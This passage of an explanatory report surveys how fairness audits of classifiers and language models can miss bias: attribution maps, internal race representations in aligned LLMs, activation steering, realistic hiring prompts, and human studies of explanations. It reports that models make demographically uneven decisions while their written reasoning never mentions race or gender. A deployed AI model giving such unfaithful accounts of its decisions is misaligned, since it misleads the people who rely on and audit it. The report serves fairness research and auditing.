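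Tong and Kagal name two weaknesses besides the poor estimates. The auditor can bias the analysis, for instance by misjudging why a region is highlighted. Their example pictures for the gender concepts showed mostly white people, so the scores partly measured race. The method can also take a lot of work, since judging a Grad-CAM map takes about as long as labelling the picture by gender. Maps could save time if they revealed several biases at once, but when they trained a network to be biased about both gender and jersey colour, most maps highlighted the jersey and the effect of gender was hard to estimate.

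The study was small, and its networks differed in their training data and had not been debiased. Later experiments had better results when the researchers knew exactly where the misleading cue was. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) added a ball to every picture of a cat. In networks trained on these pictures, the ball received about 0.3 to 0.8 of the attribution, compared with 0.05 to 0.1 in networks trained without balls. Serianni and colleagues trained networks to tell water birds from land birds and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the match rate rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21, and the overlap between the attribution map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

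The same kind of score was less dependable on faces. When Serianni and colleagues varied the correlation between "male" and "wavy hair" in the training data, the similarity of the two maps closely followed the correlation, but it did not change for "blond hair". They suspect that a hidden feature links blond hair to gender in these pictures, in which case balancing the labels would not remove the bias.

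Knowing where a feature appears in an image does not guarantee a correct audit result. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some networks to rely on a small text tag and confirmed that others ignored it. They measured how closely each network's attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.71 in the networks that used the tag and 0.76 in those that ignored it. For estimating age from hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56. Perhaps the maps highlight a tag partly because it has sharp edges. A necktie also has sharp edges, so some attribution could remain on it after a network stops using it.

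None of the attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested could reliably detect a network's reliance on a blurred background. Tong and Kagal expected the same difficulty with lighting and image quality, because people who look at an attribution map expect to find an object. Skin tone is probably hard to audit for a similar reason, since it covers the whole face, and a rectangle around the face also contains the other features a network might legitimately use. Auditors can instead compare error rates on photographs labelled by skin tone, which doesn't require choosing a region.

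## Language models that give even decisions but still encode group membership

A developer who adds an attribution penalty to a hate speech classifier knows which words the penalty targets. Large language models go through broader training, called alignment, in which developers reward answers that people judge to be helpful, harmless and fair, without specifying a column or list of words to ignore. Many aligned models now make the same decision when an auditor changes the name on a loan application, but their internal activity still differs with the race that the name suggests. In some experiments, the decisions became uneven when the prompt changed. An auditor who tests inputs and outputs on only one kind of prompt therefore can't tell whether training removed a bias or only suppressed it.

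Earlier models often gave different decisions when only a person's group changed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) varied the applicant's race in real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants.

### Removed and suppressed bias

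Suppose a name associated with Black applicants affects a model's approval score in two ways, one lowering the score by $a$ and the other raising it by $b$:

$$s = s_0 - a g + b g$$

Here $g$ is 1 for such a name and 0 for any other. Both $a$ and $b$ are zero if training removed the bias, but they might both be 3 if training suppressed it. The score is $s_0$ either way, so changing the name has no effect. The gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion attributions for $g$ are also zero in both models, because they all measure how the output responds to the name.

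The two models behave differently only when something disturbs the balance. If an unusual prompt halves $b$, the second model subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds score of every applicant with such a name, which lowers a 50% chance of approval to 18%. An auditor could test many contexts to look for such a prompt, or look inside the model for effects that cancel out.

### Even mortgage decisions

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined the internals of language models using 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications they had created. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. They restricted it to two answers, approve or deny,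 and recorded both its decision and the difference between the two answers' scores.

The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, so any average bias on this prompt is probably small. The margins didn't differ significantly either, which is stronger evidence because a weak bias could shift them without reversing any clear-cut decision.

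As a language model processes a text, each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Tripathy and Buckmann compared these representations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. If $h^l_{i,B}$ and $h^l_{i,W}$ are the representations of the two applications in pair $i$ at layer $l$, the average difference over $N$ pairs is

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

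The length of this vector grew from almost zero at the start to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a demographic signal and then suppresses it.

The difference was about 1% of the size of the whole representation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so its growth between those layers seems roughly proportional to the growth of the whole representation. The final drop may be partly an artefact, since the standard software for running such models rescales the last layer's output before returning it. But the model's representations of the two sets of names clearly still differ just before it answers.

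### Pushing the representation towards one group

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it to the model's representations while the model was running, a technique called activation steering:

$$\tilde h^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$$

The direction $d$ is +1 to push towards the average for Black names and −1 for White names. The multiplier $\alpha$ went up to 40. The test covered 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names.

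| Original decision | Push towards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Black names | Nearly all became denials at the highest multiplier in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black name, approved | White names | Few changes |
| White name, denied | Black names | Few changes |
| Black name, denied | White names | Few changes |

Tripathy and Buckmann describe this pattern as an asymmetric hidden bias, but a simple association between Black names and credit risk would explain most of it. A push towards Black names would turn approvals into denials, and a push towards White names would leave approvals unchanged. The last row is surprising because the same association should have turned some denials into approvals. Perhaps many of the denied applicants had credit too poor for a push of this size to get them approved.

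The main reason for caution is the size of the intervention. Changing the name moves the representation by $\mu^l$ on average, which changed 22 decisions in 1,500 pairs. A multiplier of 40 moves it forty times as far, by about 40% of the representation's size, which no name on an application would do. The experiment shows that the model's decision can depend on this direction, but not that it does for real applicants.

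A push of the same length in the opposite direction left the approvals mostly unchanged (second row of the table), which makes it less likely that the decisions flipped only because a large push in any direction damages the model. Tripathy and Buckmann also pushed the model along differences between names from the same racial group, and far fewer decisions flipped. But those differences were much smaller, so the same multiplier produced a weaker push. A better control would scale them to the same length as the racial difference.

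The same problem affects another of their experiments. Steering in the late layers did little, so they added the difference from a late layer at layer 24 instead. The difference from layer 46 flipped every approval at a multiplier of only 10. They conclude that the late difference carries information relevant to the decision, not just noise. But this difference is also a much longer vector than the one from layer 24, which could explain why a smaller multiplier was enough.

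The results varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B also gave even decisions and had a growing internal difference, but steering worked best in later layers and on applicants with Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable changes because the model stopped giving coherent answers. An auditor could not have predicted from one of these models which applicants steering would affect in another.

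Tripathy and Buckmann also found prompts that never mentioned race but led Gemma to approve fewer applicants with Black names. They could also make the model discriminate by training only 5,888 added parameters. This is weaker evidence of a hidden bias because the training rewarded the model for denying applicants with Black names, so the model only needed to be able to tell the names apart.

### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

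A hidden difference is more worrying if ordinary prompts can make it affect decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that this can happen in hiring (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*). They gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

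With a simple prompt, the open models tested showed gaps of less than about two percentage points between Black and White candidates. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

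The racial gap was hard to predict. It disappeared when the three commercial models had to write a short justification before answering, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing all the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so that wording probably did not cause the gap.

Removing the names would not have been enough either. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Open models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may differ in prestige or other ways, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

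Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal activity in a way that provides better evidence. Using a separate set of artificial prompts, they found a direction $u$ in each layer that distinguished the two racial groups, and another for gender. They then set every representation $v$ to the midpoint between the groups along each direction:

$$v' = v - \left(\langle v, u\rangle - b\right)u$$

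The product $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint. If representations of Black candidates average 4 on this scale and those of White candidates average 2, the edit moves every representation to 3. It leaves the rest of the representation in that layer unchanged.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. It also worked on the college résumés, even though the directions came from prompts that signalled race in other ways. This supports the view that the models were inferring race from the college. Karvonen and Marks say that Nguyen and Tan had earlier used a related method to roughly halve the bias in two smaller models (*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, 2025), but that the results transferred poorly between prompt templates.

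The edit was not perfectly selective. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias. But if the groups are equal in size, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group adds only 6 points to the average, so the edit must have changed something else too. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell by 3.7 points, more than any other model's.

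A model's even decisions in one part of a lender's work may also be weak evidence about its decisions in another. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for mortgage agents, asked seven models which bank deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged transfers from English names in 15.7% of cases and transfers from non-English names in 74.0%. A name is also only one possible signal of group membership. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues such as names and dialects are interchangeable, and questioned letting a single cue stand for a group.

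### When less awareness of race means more bias

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a case where a weaker internal representation of race was a step backwards. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, using 9,232 prompts about the words "black" and "white". The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" goes with a word such as "revolver". The implicit prompts asked the model to match the two words with "wallet" and "revolver", or with other pairs of positive and negative words.

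Alignment cut the share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on the explicit prompts but raised it from 64.1% to 91.4% on the implicit prompts, where random matching would give about 50%. The aligned model's share fell to 38.5% when names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" replaced the two colour words. It was 93.6% when the prompt made clear that the two words referred to colours.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model interpreted "black" and "white" as colours and that its safety training therefore had no effect. To test this, they took the internal activity for these words from an implicit prompt and inserted it into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how far the probability of each answer moved, averaged over the layers:

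$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means the inserted activity favoured "color". In the aligned 8-billion-parameter model, the ambiguous words scored 0.188, almost the same as words that clearly meant colours (0.189), while names scored −0.345. In the base model, the ambiguous words scored −0.022, which means the model represented both meanings about equally.

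The researchers then strengthened the aligned model's representation of race. Inserting activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, and training the model to interpret "black" and "white" as races lowered it to 42.4%. The same training also reduced explicit bias, but in some versions the model did not answer about 17% of the prompts, up from 0.7%.

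These interventions make the explanation more convincing, but they were run on the smaller model, which was a poor example of explicit fairness because it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model did so for only 8.1%. The implicit answers also may not show racial bias. If the model takes "black" to mean a colour, matching it with "revolver" may reflect the colour of revolvers. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial. That definition makes sense for text that people will read, but it is less clearly relevant to a loan decision.

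The finding still matters for audits because a test that scored models higher for weaker representations of race would rank the aligned Llama higher, even though its answers to these ambiguous prompts were more biased.

### Whether an unused representation is a bias

The usual definitions of bias, individual unfairness and group disparity, concern a model's outputs, so a representation that changes no decision is not a bias under them. Gemma showed almost none of either on the mortgage prompt. Legitimate tasks, such as translating a letter or explaining a discrimination case, also require a model to encode some information about names and groups. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should remove such representations, since doing so might make the model worse at other things.

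A model that gives even decisions on a test prompt may still become biased in deployment, where a lender will add its own instructions, documents and examples, and later replace them. If the model can still tell the groups apart and its decisions are even only because opposing effects cancel out, any of these changes could make them uneven. A model that had lost the information could not become biased in this way. It seems best to treat the encoded group membership as a risk factor, and to test how large a change is needed before it affects decisions.

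The most direct evidence would be a gap between groups that appears under prompts a company might really use and shrinks when the auditor neutralises the representation. The hiring experiments show both. In the mortgage experiments, decisions were even and artificial steering had an effect, but the steering was far outside the normal range. Researchers could strengthen that evidence by starting with a steering multiplier of 1 and reporting the smallest multiplier that changes a given share of decisions. Results for random directions of the same length would make that number easier to interpret.

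An internal measurement would also be useful if it could predict which models will later become biased. Karvonen and Marks tested this by tracing the hiring decision back to features inside each model. Models with more race and gender features among the influential ones seemed to show more bias in realistic settings. But they had few models and many ways to do the analysis, and they don't draw strong conclusions. They also tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but the results were inconsistent.

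Gemma-3-12B appears in both sets of experiments, and comparing the results shows the risk of reading too much into steering. Steering the model towards Black names turned approvals into denials in the mortgage task, but the bias that emerged in the hiring task favoured Black candidates. The tasks are different, so the results don't contradict each other. But a company that had used the steering result to predict which group its hiring tool would favour would have been wrong.

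Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding such vectors at critical layers doesn't systematically change decisions. A pass-or-fail version of this test would need a limit on the multiplier, because a large enough one will probably disrupt any model. The test would also require access to the model's internals, as audits that use gradients or attention weights do. Outside auditors have that access for Gemma but not for most commercial models, which they can test only by changing the input and watching the output.

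### How much reliance the evidence supports

When an auditor changes a proxy such as neighbourhood instead of a name, a different decision is harder to interpret, because the model may be responding to useful information. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) therefore compares how much the model relies on proxies with how much the evidence supports relying on them.

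They asked four language models which of two simulated patients should get treatment first. In the main version, each patient had twelve numerical fields. Eight always carried information about the patient's risk. The other four were proxies, whose values tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups. Wu and Xiao decided how much the proxies contributed to the true risk, so they knew the right answer. They then switched one patient's proxy values to those the patient would have had in the other group, and measured the change in how often the model chose that patient:

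$$\mathrm{PSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\left[\frac{Z_{p10} + Z_{p11}}{2} - \frac{Z_{p00} + Z_{p01}}{2}\right]$$

$Z_{pao}$ is 1 if the model chooses the patient in pair $p$ when the patient's group is $a$ and the presentation order is $o$, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over both orders cancels any general preference for the patient who comes first.

Wu and Xiao apply the same switch to two references. One is the rule that generated the true risk. The other is a Bayesian linear regression that learns from the same 80 labelled patients as the language model. If $X$ holds the patients' fields and $y$ their risk scores, its average estimate of the weights is

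$$\hat\theta = \left(X^\top X + 0.25\,I\right)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The term $0.25\,I$ comes from the assumptions about noise and typical weights, and pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. A model relies on the proxies too much if it moves more than the reference, and too little if it moves less. The regression is a reasonable standard here because the true rule is linear. A lender's data may not follow a linear rule, so an auditor would have to defend the choice of reference.

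The table shows the reliance in percentage points when the proxies carried no information, so every figure should be zero. The neutral names for the proxies sounded like biomarkers and the social names referred to neighbourhoods and occupations, but the numbers were the same under both sets of names.

| Model | Neutral names, no examples | Social names, no examples | Neutral names, 80 examples | Social names, 80 examples |
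|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7 | −1.0 | 21.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22.7 | 7.6 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 20.2 | 11.1 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.2 | 15.7 | 24.2 | 17.2 |

The figures without examples are high partly because that prompt included a statement that higher values meant greater severity. The prompt with examples omitted this statement, and the regression's average reliance on those examples was zero.

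Social names lowered every model's reliance on the fields when there were no examples, and almost eliminated it in Sonnet. Alignment may have made the models cautious about fields linked to social groups. Wu and Xiao point out that the names' meanings also matter, since a higher "community health index" suggests that a patient needs less help. Higher values suggest lower need for two of the four social names (community health and access to care) and higher need for the other two (residential risk and occupational exposure). Because the audit switches all four at once, their effects could cancel, so Sonnet's score of −1.0 may not mean that it ignored the fields. Switching them one at a time would show whether it did.

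The caution, if that is what it was, was also a drawback when the proxies did carry information. In one such test without examples, the true rule implied a reliance of 10.1 points. Sonnet relied on the proxies too much with neutral names (17.2 points) and too little with social names (−0.5 points).

With 80 examples, Sonnet's reliance on the social fields rose from −1.0 to 18.6 points. The examples did not justify this increase. When Wu and Xiao constructed them so that no proxy correlated linearly with risk, Sonnet's reliance was still 15.7 points, compared with −1.0 for the regression. The other eight fields all raised the risk, so Sonnet may have learned that higher numbers are worse and applied this to every column. Consistent with this explanation, its reliance was lower when Wu and Xiao replaced the proxies' numbers with four ordered levels, and close to zero with arbitrary letter codes.

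An auditor who tested Sonnet with social names and no examples would have found almost no reliance on the proxies, but the model would have behaved very differently for a hospital that added 80 past cases to the prompt. The effect of the instructions against stereotypes that lowered unfairness in hate speech detection could depend just as much on what else is in the prompt.

The models also failed to adjust when the proxies became useful. As Wu and Xiao raised the proxies' contribution to risk, the regression's reliance on them rose from 0 to 23 points, while DeepSeek's went from 24 to 21. DeepSeek therefore relied on the proxies far too much at the start and about the right amount at the end, but an audit that looked only at the size of the effect would judge both cases alike. An attribution threshold has the same weakness because it ignores how much the feature predicts.

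In a test on real hospital records, Sonnet's choices moved by only 0.2 points when the researchers switched patients' insurers and admission sources to values typical of the other racial group. But most of the switches hardly changed the insurance field. When they changed the insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid and made that field predictive, the choices moved by 40.3 points, about four times as much as the true rule implied. A finding of no effect is therefore useful only if the test changes the input enough to reveal one.

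### Models that reason before they answer

Input attributions are particularly hard to interpret for models that write out their reasoning, which is why Wang and colleagues left such models out of their hate speech study. If $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the reasoning, the chance of a favourable decision is

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, r)$$

An attribution method that starts from the final answer normally holds the written reasoning fixed, so it measures the name's effect on the answer given that reasoning but misses its effect on the reasoning itself. Suppose a model writes a favourable assessment in 50% of attempts with one name and 40% with another, and its answer always follows its assessment. With the assessment held fixed, the name's attribution is zero, even though the rate of favourable answers differs by 10 percentage points between the two names.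 The reasoning acts as a proxy for the name, like the postcode in the lending example.

Scoring the words of the model's reasoning would probably not help, because the reasoning may not mention the group. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronoun changed, in a setting with a gap of 10 to 11 points. None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender as a factor. In one case, the model recommended "Tamika Williams" for an interview, saying that skills from a military career were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies. An attribution method might correctly highlight "transferable" without showing why the model used that word for only one candidate.

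An auditor could instead measure how the name changes the probability of the whole written reasoning. But changing the name also changes harmless parts of the text, such as the name itself and the pronouns, and the score would mix these with changes in the assessment. Another option is to trace back from a layer inside the model. When models reasoned before answering, Karvonen and Marks found demographic features more easily by tracing back from layers about 70% of the way through the model than from the final output. This finding comes from the same exploratory analysis as their attempt to predict bias, so it is more a lead for further research than a method for auditors.

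Changing the name and letting the model reason again captures both routes, but the answers then vary by chance. GPT-5.6 Terra reasons by default. In the patient task with neutral names, 80 examples and uninformative proxies, its reliance was 29.3 points in the first round and averaged 21.2 over two later runs with identical prompts. Chance matters less for an average over many applicants, since the auditor can run each version once and compare the totals, but it is a serious problem for finding individual biased decisions. If one applicant has about a 50% chance of approval, 100 runs with each name give a standard error of 7 percentage points for the difference. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take 800 runs with each name.

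## What people conclude when the sensitive feature is not highlighted

An audit often ends with a person looking at a display of the scores, such as a comment with its most influential words coloured or a bar chart of an applicant's features. The person then decides whether the prediction, or the whole model, is fair. In the experiments below, people's judgements depended heavily on whether the highlighted features looked objectionable. They were more likely to notice bias when a display showed the influence of gender, but not when the same bias came through a proxy.

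### Judging bias from coloured words

Wang and colleagues added a small human study to their automatic tests. They used 48 comments about race that the models had classified correctly, half by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. Annotators first judged whether each comment was toxic. They then saw attributions from three methods and rated each display from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to interpret and on how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. The researchers correlated the bias ratings with individual unfairness.

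| Attribution method | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.433 | 2.920 |
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.256 |
| Occlusion | 0.342 | 2.780 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.254 | 2.518 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.123 | 3.179 |
| Input times gradient, mean | −0.078 | 2.439 |

Input times gradient with the L2 norm was one of the better methods in the automatic tests, and annotators found it the easiest to interpret, but it hardly helped them find bias. Attention was the second most helpful method, although annotators found it the hardest to interpret.

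One possible reason is that the automatic test uses only the identity word's score, while a person sees that word among all the others. Suppose the identity word scores 0.30 in one comment, where an insult scores 0.90, and 0.10 in another, where no other word scores above 0.05. The automatic test ranks the first comment as more suspicious. But if the display scales its colours to the strongest word in each comment, the identity word looks pale in the first and is the darkest word in the second, so a person may rank them the other way round.

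Showing whether a score is positive or negative also seems to confuse people. The two occlusion displays contained scores of the same size, but the annotators did better without the sign, and four of the six said that unsigned displays helped them more. An identity word coloured as evidence against toxicity may look reassuring, although the prediction depends on it just as much.

The sample is too small to rank the methods with confidence. If each comment had one independent rating, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.17 to 0.64 for absolute occlusion and −0.17 to 0.39 for input times gradient with the L2 norm. The results also varied between subsets. The correlation for attention was 0.138 among displays that annotators rated at least 3 for ease of interpretation, but 0.572 in a subset labelled "correct predictions only". It's unclear what the latter subset contains, because the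 description of the sample implies that all 48 predictions were correct.

The study also had no condition in which annotators rated bias without seeing attributions, so some of the correlation may come from the comments themselves. For instance, people might be able to guess which comments a model is likely to treat unfairly.

### Gender and a proxy for gender in loan decisions

The annotators knew they were looking for racial bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested people who had no such warning at first. The 350 online participants used a model's help to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The applications came from the lending site Prosper, but the researchers added a gender to each so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time.

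In one version, the model and the participants saw the applicant's gender. In the other, they saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. Cramér's V between university and gender was at least 0.417, compared with at most 0.082 for any other categorical feature.

Each participant first judged five women and five men. In both versions, the model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, so the ratio of its acceptance rates was

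$$\frac{2/5}{3/5} \approx 0.67$$

Under US anti-discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Both versions had the same ratio, so the experiment can show whether people judge the same gap differently when it comes through a university instead of gender.

Some participants also saw a bar chart of how each feature had influenced the prediction. Those whose chart included gender were significantly more likely to consider the model unfair than those who saw no chart, but a chart that included university made no significant difference. Some participants accepted how the model scored the colleges, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college that they "didn't go to a good college". The researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings, so college quality was a poor reason for the prediction.

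The charts also made decisions less equal in both versions, because participants accepted fewer women. People who saw the gender chart therefore noticed more bias but also went along with more of it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them. Accuracy also rose, because the researchers had built a difference between women and men into the repayment records. A lender that cared only about predicting repayment would find the charts helpful.

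After the first ten applicants, the researchers told every participant that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men and explained the 80% rule. Some participants in the university version also learned which universities were linked to women. The others got a general warning about proxies, with postcode and race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows results for the university version. The first row compares people who had a chart with people who did not, and the other rows compare the same people before and after the researchers gave them the information.

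| Information | Recognised more unfairness | Accepted women and men more equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | No | No, less equally |
| Model's bias, without a chart | No | No |
| Model's bias and the link to gender, without a chart | Yes | No |
| Model's bias, with a chart | On one of two measures | Yes |
| Model's bias and the link to gender, with a chart | Yes | Yes |

Knowing about the link made people more suspicious of the model, but they changed their decisions only if they could also see how the model had used the university. A general warning was harder to apply. One participant who received it thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but couldn't tell from the information given whether the prediction was biased.

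The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Participants who had both the chart and the extra information recognised more unfairness than those who had neither, but their decisions were no more equal, so the main effect of the information may have been to undo the harm from the chart. The information also included a target ratio, and some participants may have accepted more women just to meet it. The participants were not lending professionals, who may know more about common proxies.

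### Gendered words and decisions to overrule a model

People can also misjudge a model's outcomes even when they correctly believe that it ignores gender. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw a model's recommendation. One group also saw highlights from a model that could use only words linked to the two occupations, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Another saw highlights from a model that could use only words that predict gender, such as pronouns and "husband". A third group saw no highlights.

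The researchers chose biographies for which both models gave the same recommendations. Both misclassified three of the four women professors as teachers and three of the four men teachers as professors, and got the other eight people right. The two models therefore had the same gaps between women and men on these biographies.

Participants nevertheless rated the model with occupational words an average of 3.53 out of 5 for fairness, compared with 2.54 for the model with gendered words. Those who thought the model least fair overruled 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it most fair overruled 31%. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas McCombs School of Business, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model when they saw gendered highlights than when they saw occupational ones.

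Overruling the model more often did not make people more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with occupational highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. But gendered highlights did make errors more evenly distributed between women and men. Without highlights, participants misclassified women professors as teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors. This gap fell to 9.7 points with gendered highlights and widened with occupational ones.

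A gap can shrink without better judgement. For example, a participant might follow the model except on two women it calls teachers, one of whom is a teacher and the other a professor. Overruling the model on both corrects one mistake and creates another, so the total number of mistakes stays at six.

| True occupation | Women misclassified | Men misclassified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 75% → 50% | 0% | 75 → 50 |
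| Teacher | 0% → 33% | 75% | 75 → 42 |

Schoeffer and colleagues found that both gaps shrank even though participants couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants who saw gendered highlights were more likely to change "teacher" to "professor" for a woman, whatever her real occupation.

Of these experiments, the one with occupational highlights is closest to an audit in which the sensitive feature is not highlighted. The model could not use explicitly gendered words, so participants could reasonably conclude that it did not rely on them, but they were wrong to treat this as a reason to trust its recommendations. However, the researchers deliberately selected biographies with stereotyped errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model with innocent-looking highlights would have such a gap.

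Highlighting gendered words made decisions more equal in the biography experiment, whereas charts that included gender made them less equal in the loan experiment. This may be because the biography model highlighted only words linked to gender, which gave people little reason to accept its recommendation, while the loan charts also showed ordinary reasons for a refusal, such as the loan amount and the applicant's job. One participant defended a prediction against a woman by pointing to the many negative features besides gender. Real displays will usually include such features too, so people may overrule a model less readily in practice than they did in the biography experiment.

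### What a missing highlight can support

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found seven common claims about how explanations improve fairness. It distinguishes procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made, from distributive fairness, which concerns its outcomes. An attribution on race is evidence about the procedure, but only about one aspect of it. In research on fairness in organisations, a fair procedure must also, for example, be consistent and accurate and allow people to have mistakes corrected.

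Deck and colleagues conclude that low importance of a sensitive feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness in outcomes. A model that gives the feature low importance can still be unfair through proxies, as with the lender that used only postcodes. A fair model may also need to know the group, as in the earlier example of job tenure and parental leave. Deck and colleagues give the example of college test scores, which some applicants can raise by paying for training and a second attempt. Three of the survey's researchers also ran the experiment with biographies, so the two sources are not independent, but this argument doesn't rely on the experiment.

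A reader who concludes that a model is fair because race is not highlighted is making several assumptions, and the display doesn't contain the information needed to check any of them.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Information that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Race did not affect this prediction | The attribution method missed the effect, or training hid it | The result of changing the race and running the model again |
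| Race does not affect other predictions | The examples are unrepresentative | The same test on a representative sample, under the conditions of real use |
| No other feature is an unjustified proxy | A postcode or university stands in for the group | How the features are linked to race, how the model uses them and why it needs them |
| The groups' outcomes are acceptable | Approval or error rates differ | Each group's rates and a standard for judging them |

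Which rows matter depends on what the reader means by fair. The first two are enough if fairness requires only that race not directly influence decisions. If it requires equal approval rates, the auditor needs only the rates, not the highlights. Deck and colleagues note that some researchers consider explanations unnecessary for any fairness audit. They also cite an experiment suggesting that companies have an incentive to choose whichever explanation is least likely to reveal an unfair decision. The auditor, rather than the company, should therefore choose both the examples and the attribution method.

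Proxies are the hardest part, because statistics alone can't show whether a proxy is justified. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses background knowledge to identify unjustified proxies. Its method compares people in different groups who have the same aptitude, defined as a property that matters for the task and is independent of group membership. The paper demonstrates this on examples from the German credit data. Someone still has to decide what counts as aptitude for repaying a loan, and two auditors who decide differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

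A missing highlight may still be weak evidence when the rest of this information is unavailable. Let $N$ mean that race is not highlighted, $F$ that the model is fair by the chosen standard and $U$ that it is unfair. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F \mid N)}{P(U \mid N)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(U)} \cdot \frac{P(N \mid F)}{P(N \mid U)}$$

The last fraction measures how much a missing highlight should change the reader's belief that the model is fair. Suppose half of all models are fair, and race goes unhighlighted in 90% of the fair ones and 30% of the unfair ones. The fraction is then 3, and the probability that a model without the highlight is fair rises from 50% to 75%. If developers train all the models to hide the highlight, and race then goes unhighlighted in 90% of the unfair ones too, the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. The training might also make more of the models fair, but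 the reader can't learn that from the display.

A reader who learned to trust the absence of a highlight on ordinary models would be overconfident about a penalty-trained model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states more broadly that explanation methods that approximate a model from outside cannot reliably certify its fairness.

Extra information can also correct a mistaken judgement that a model is unfair. Schoeffer and colleagues cite studies in which people's views of sensitive features changed after they learned that ignoring the features could lead to worse outcomes for disadvantaged groups, or that using them could equalise error rates. People who learn this might reconsider their objection to a lender that uses group membership to remove a gap in approval rates.

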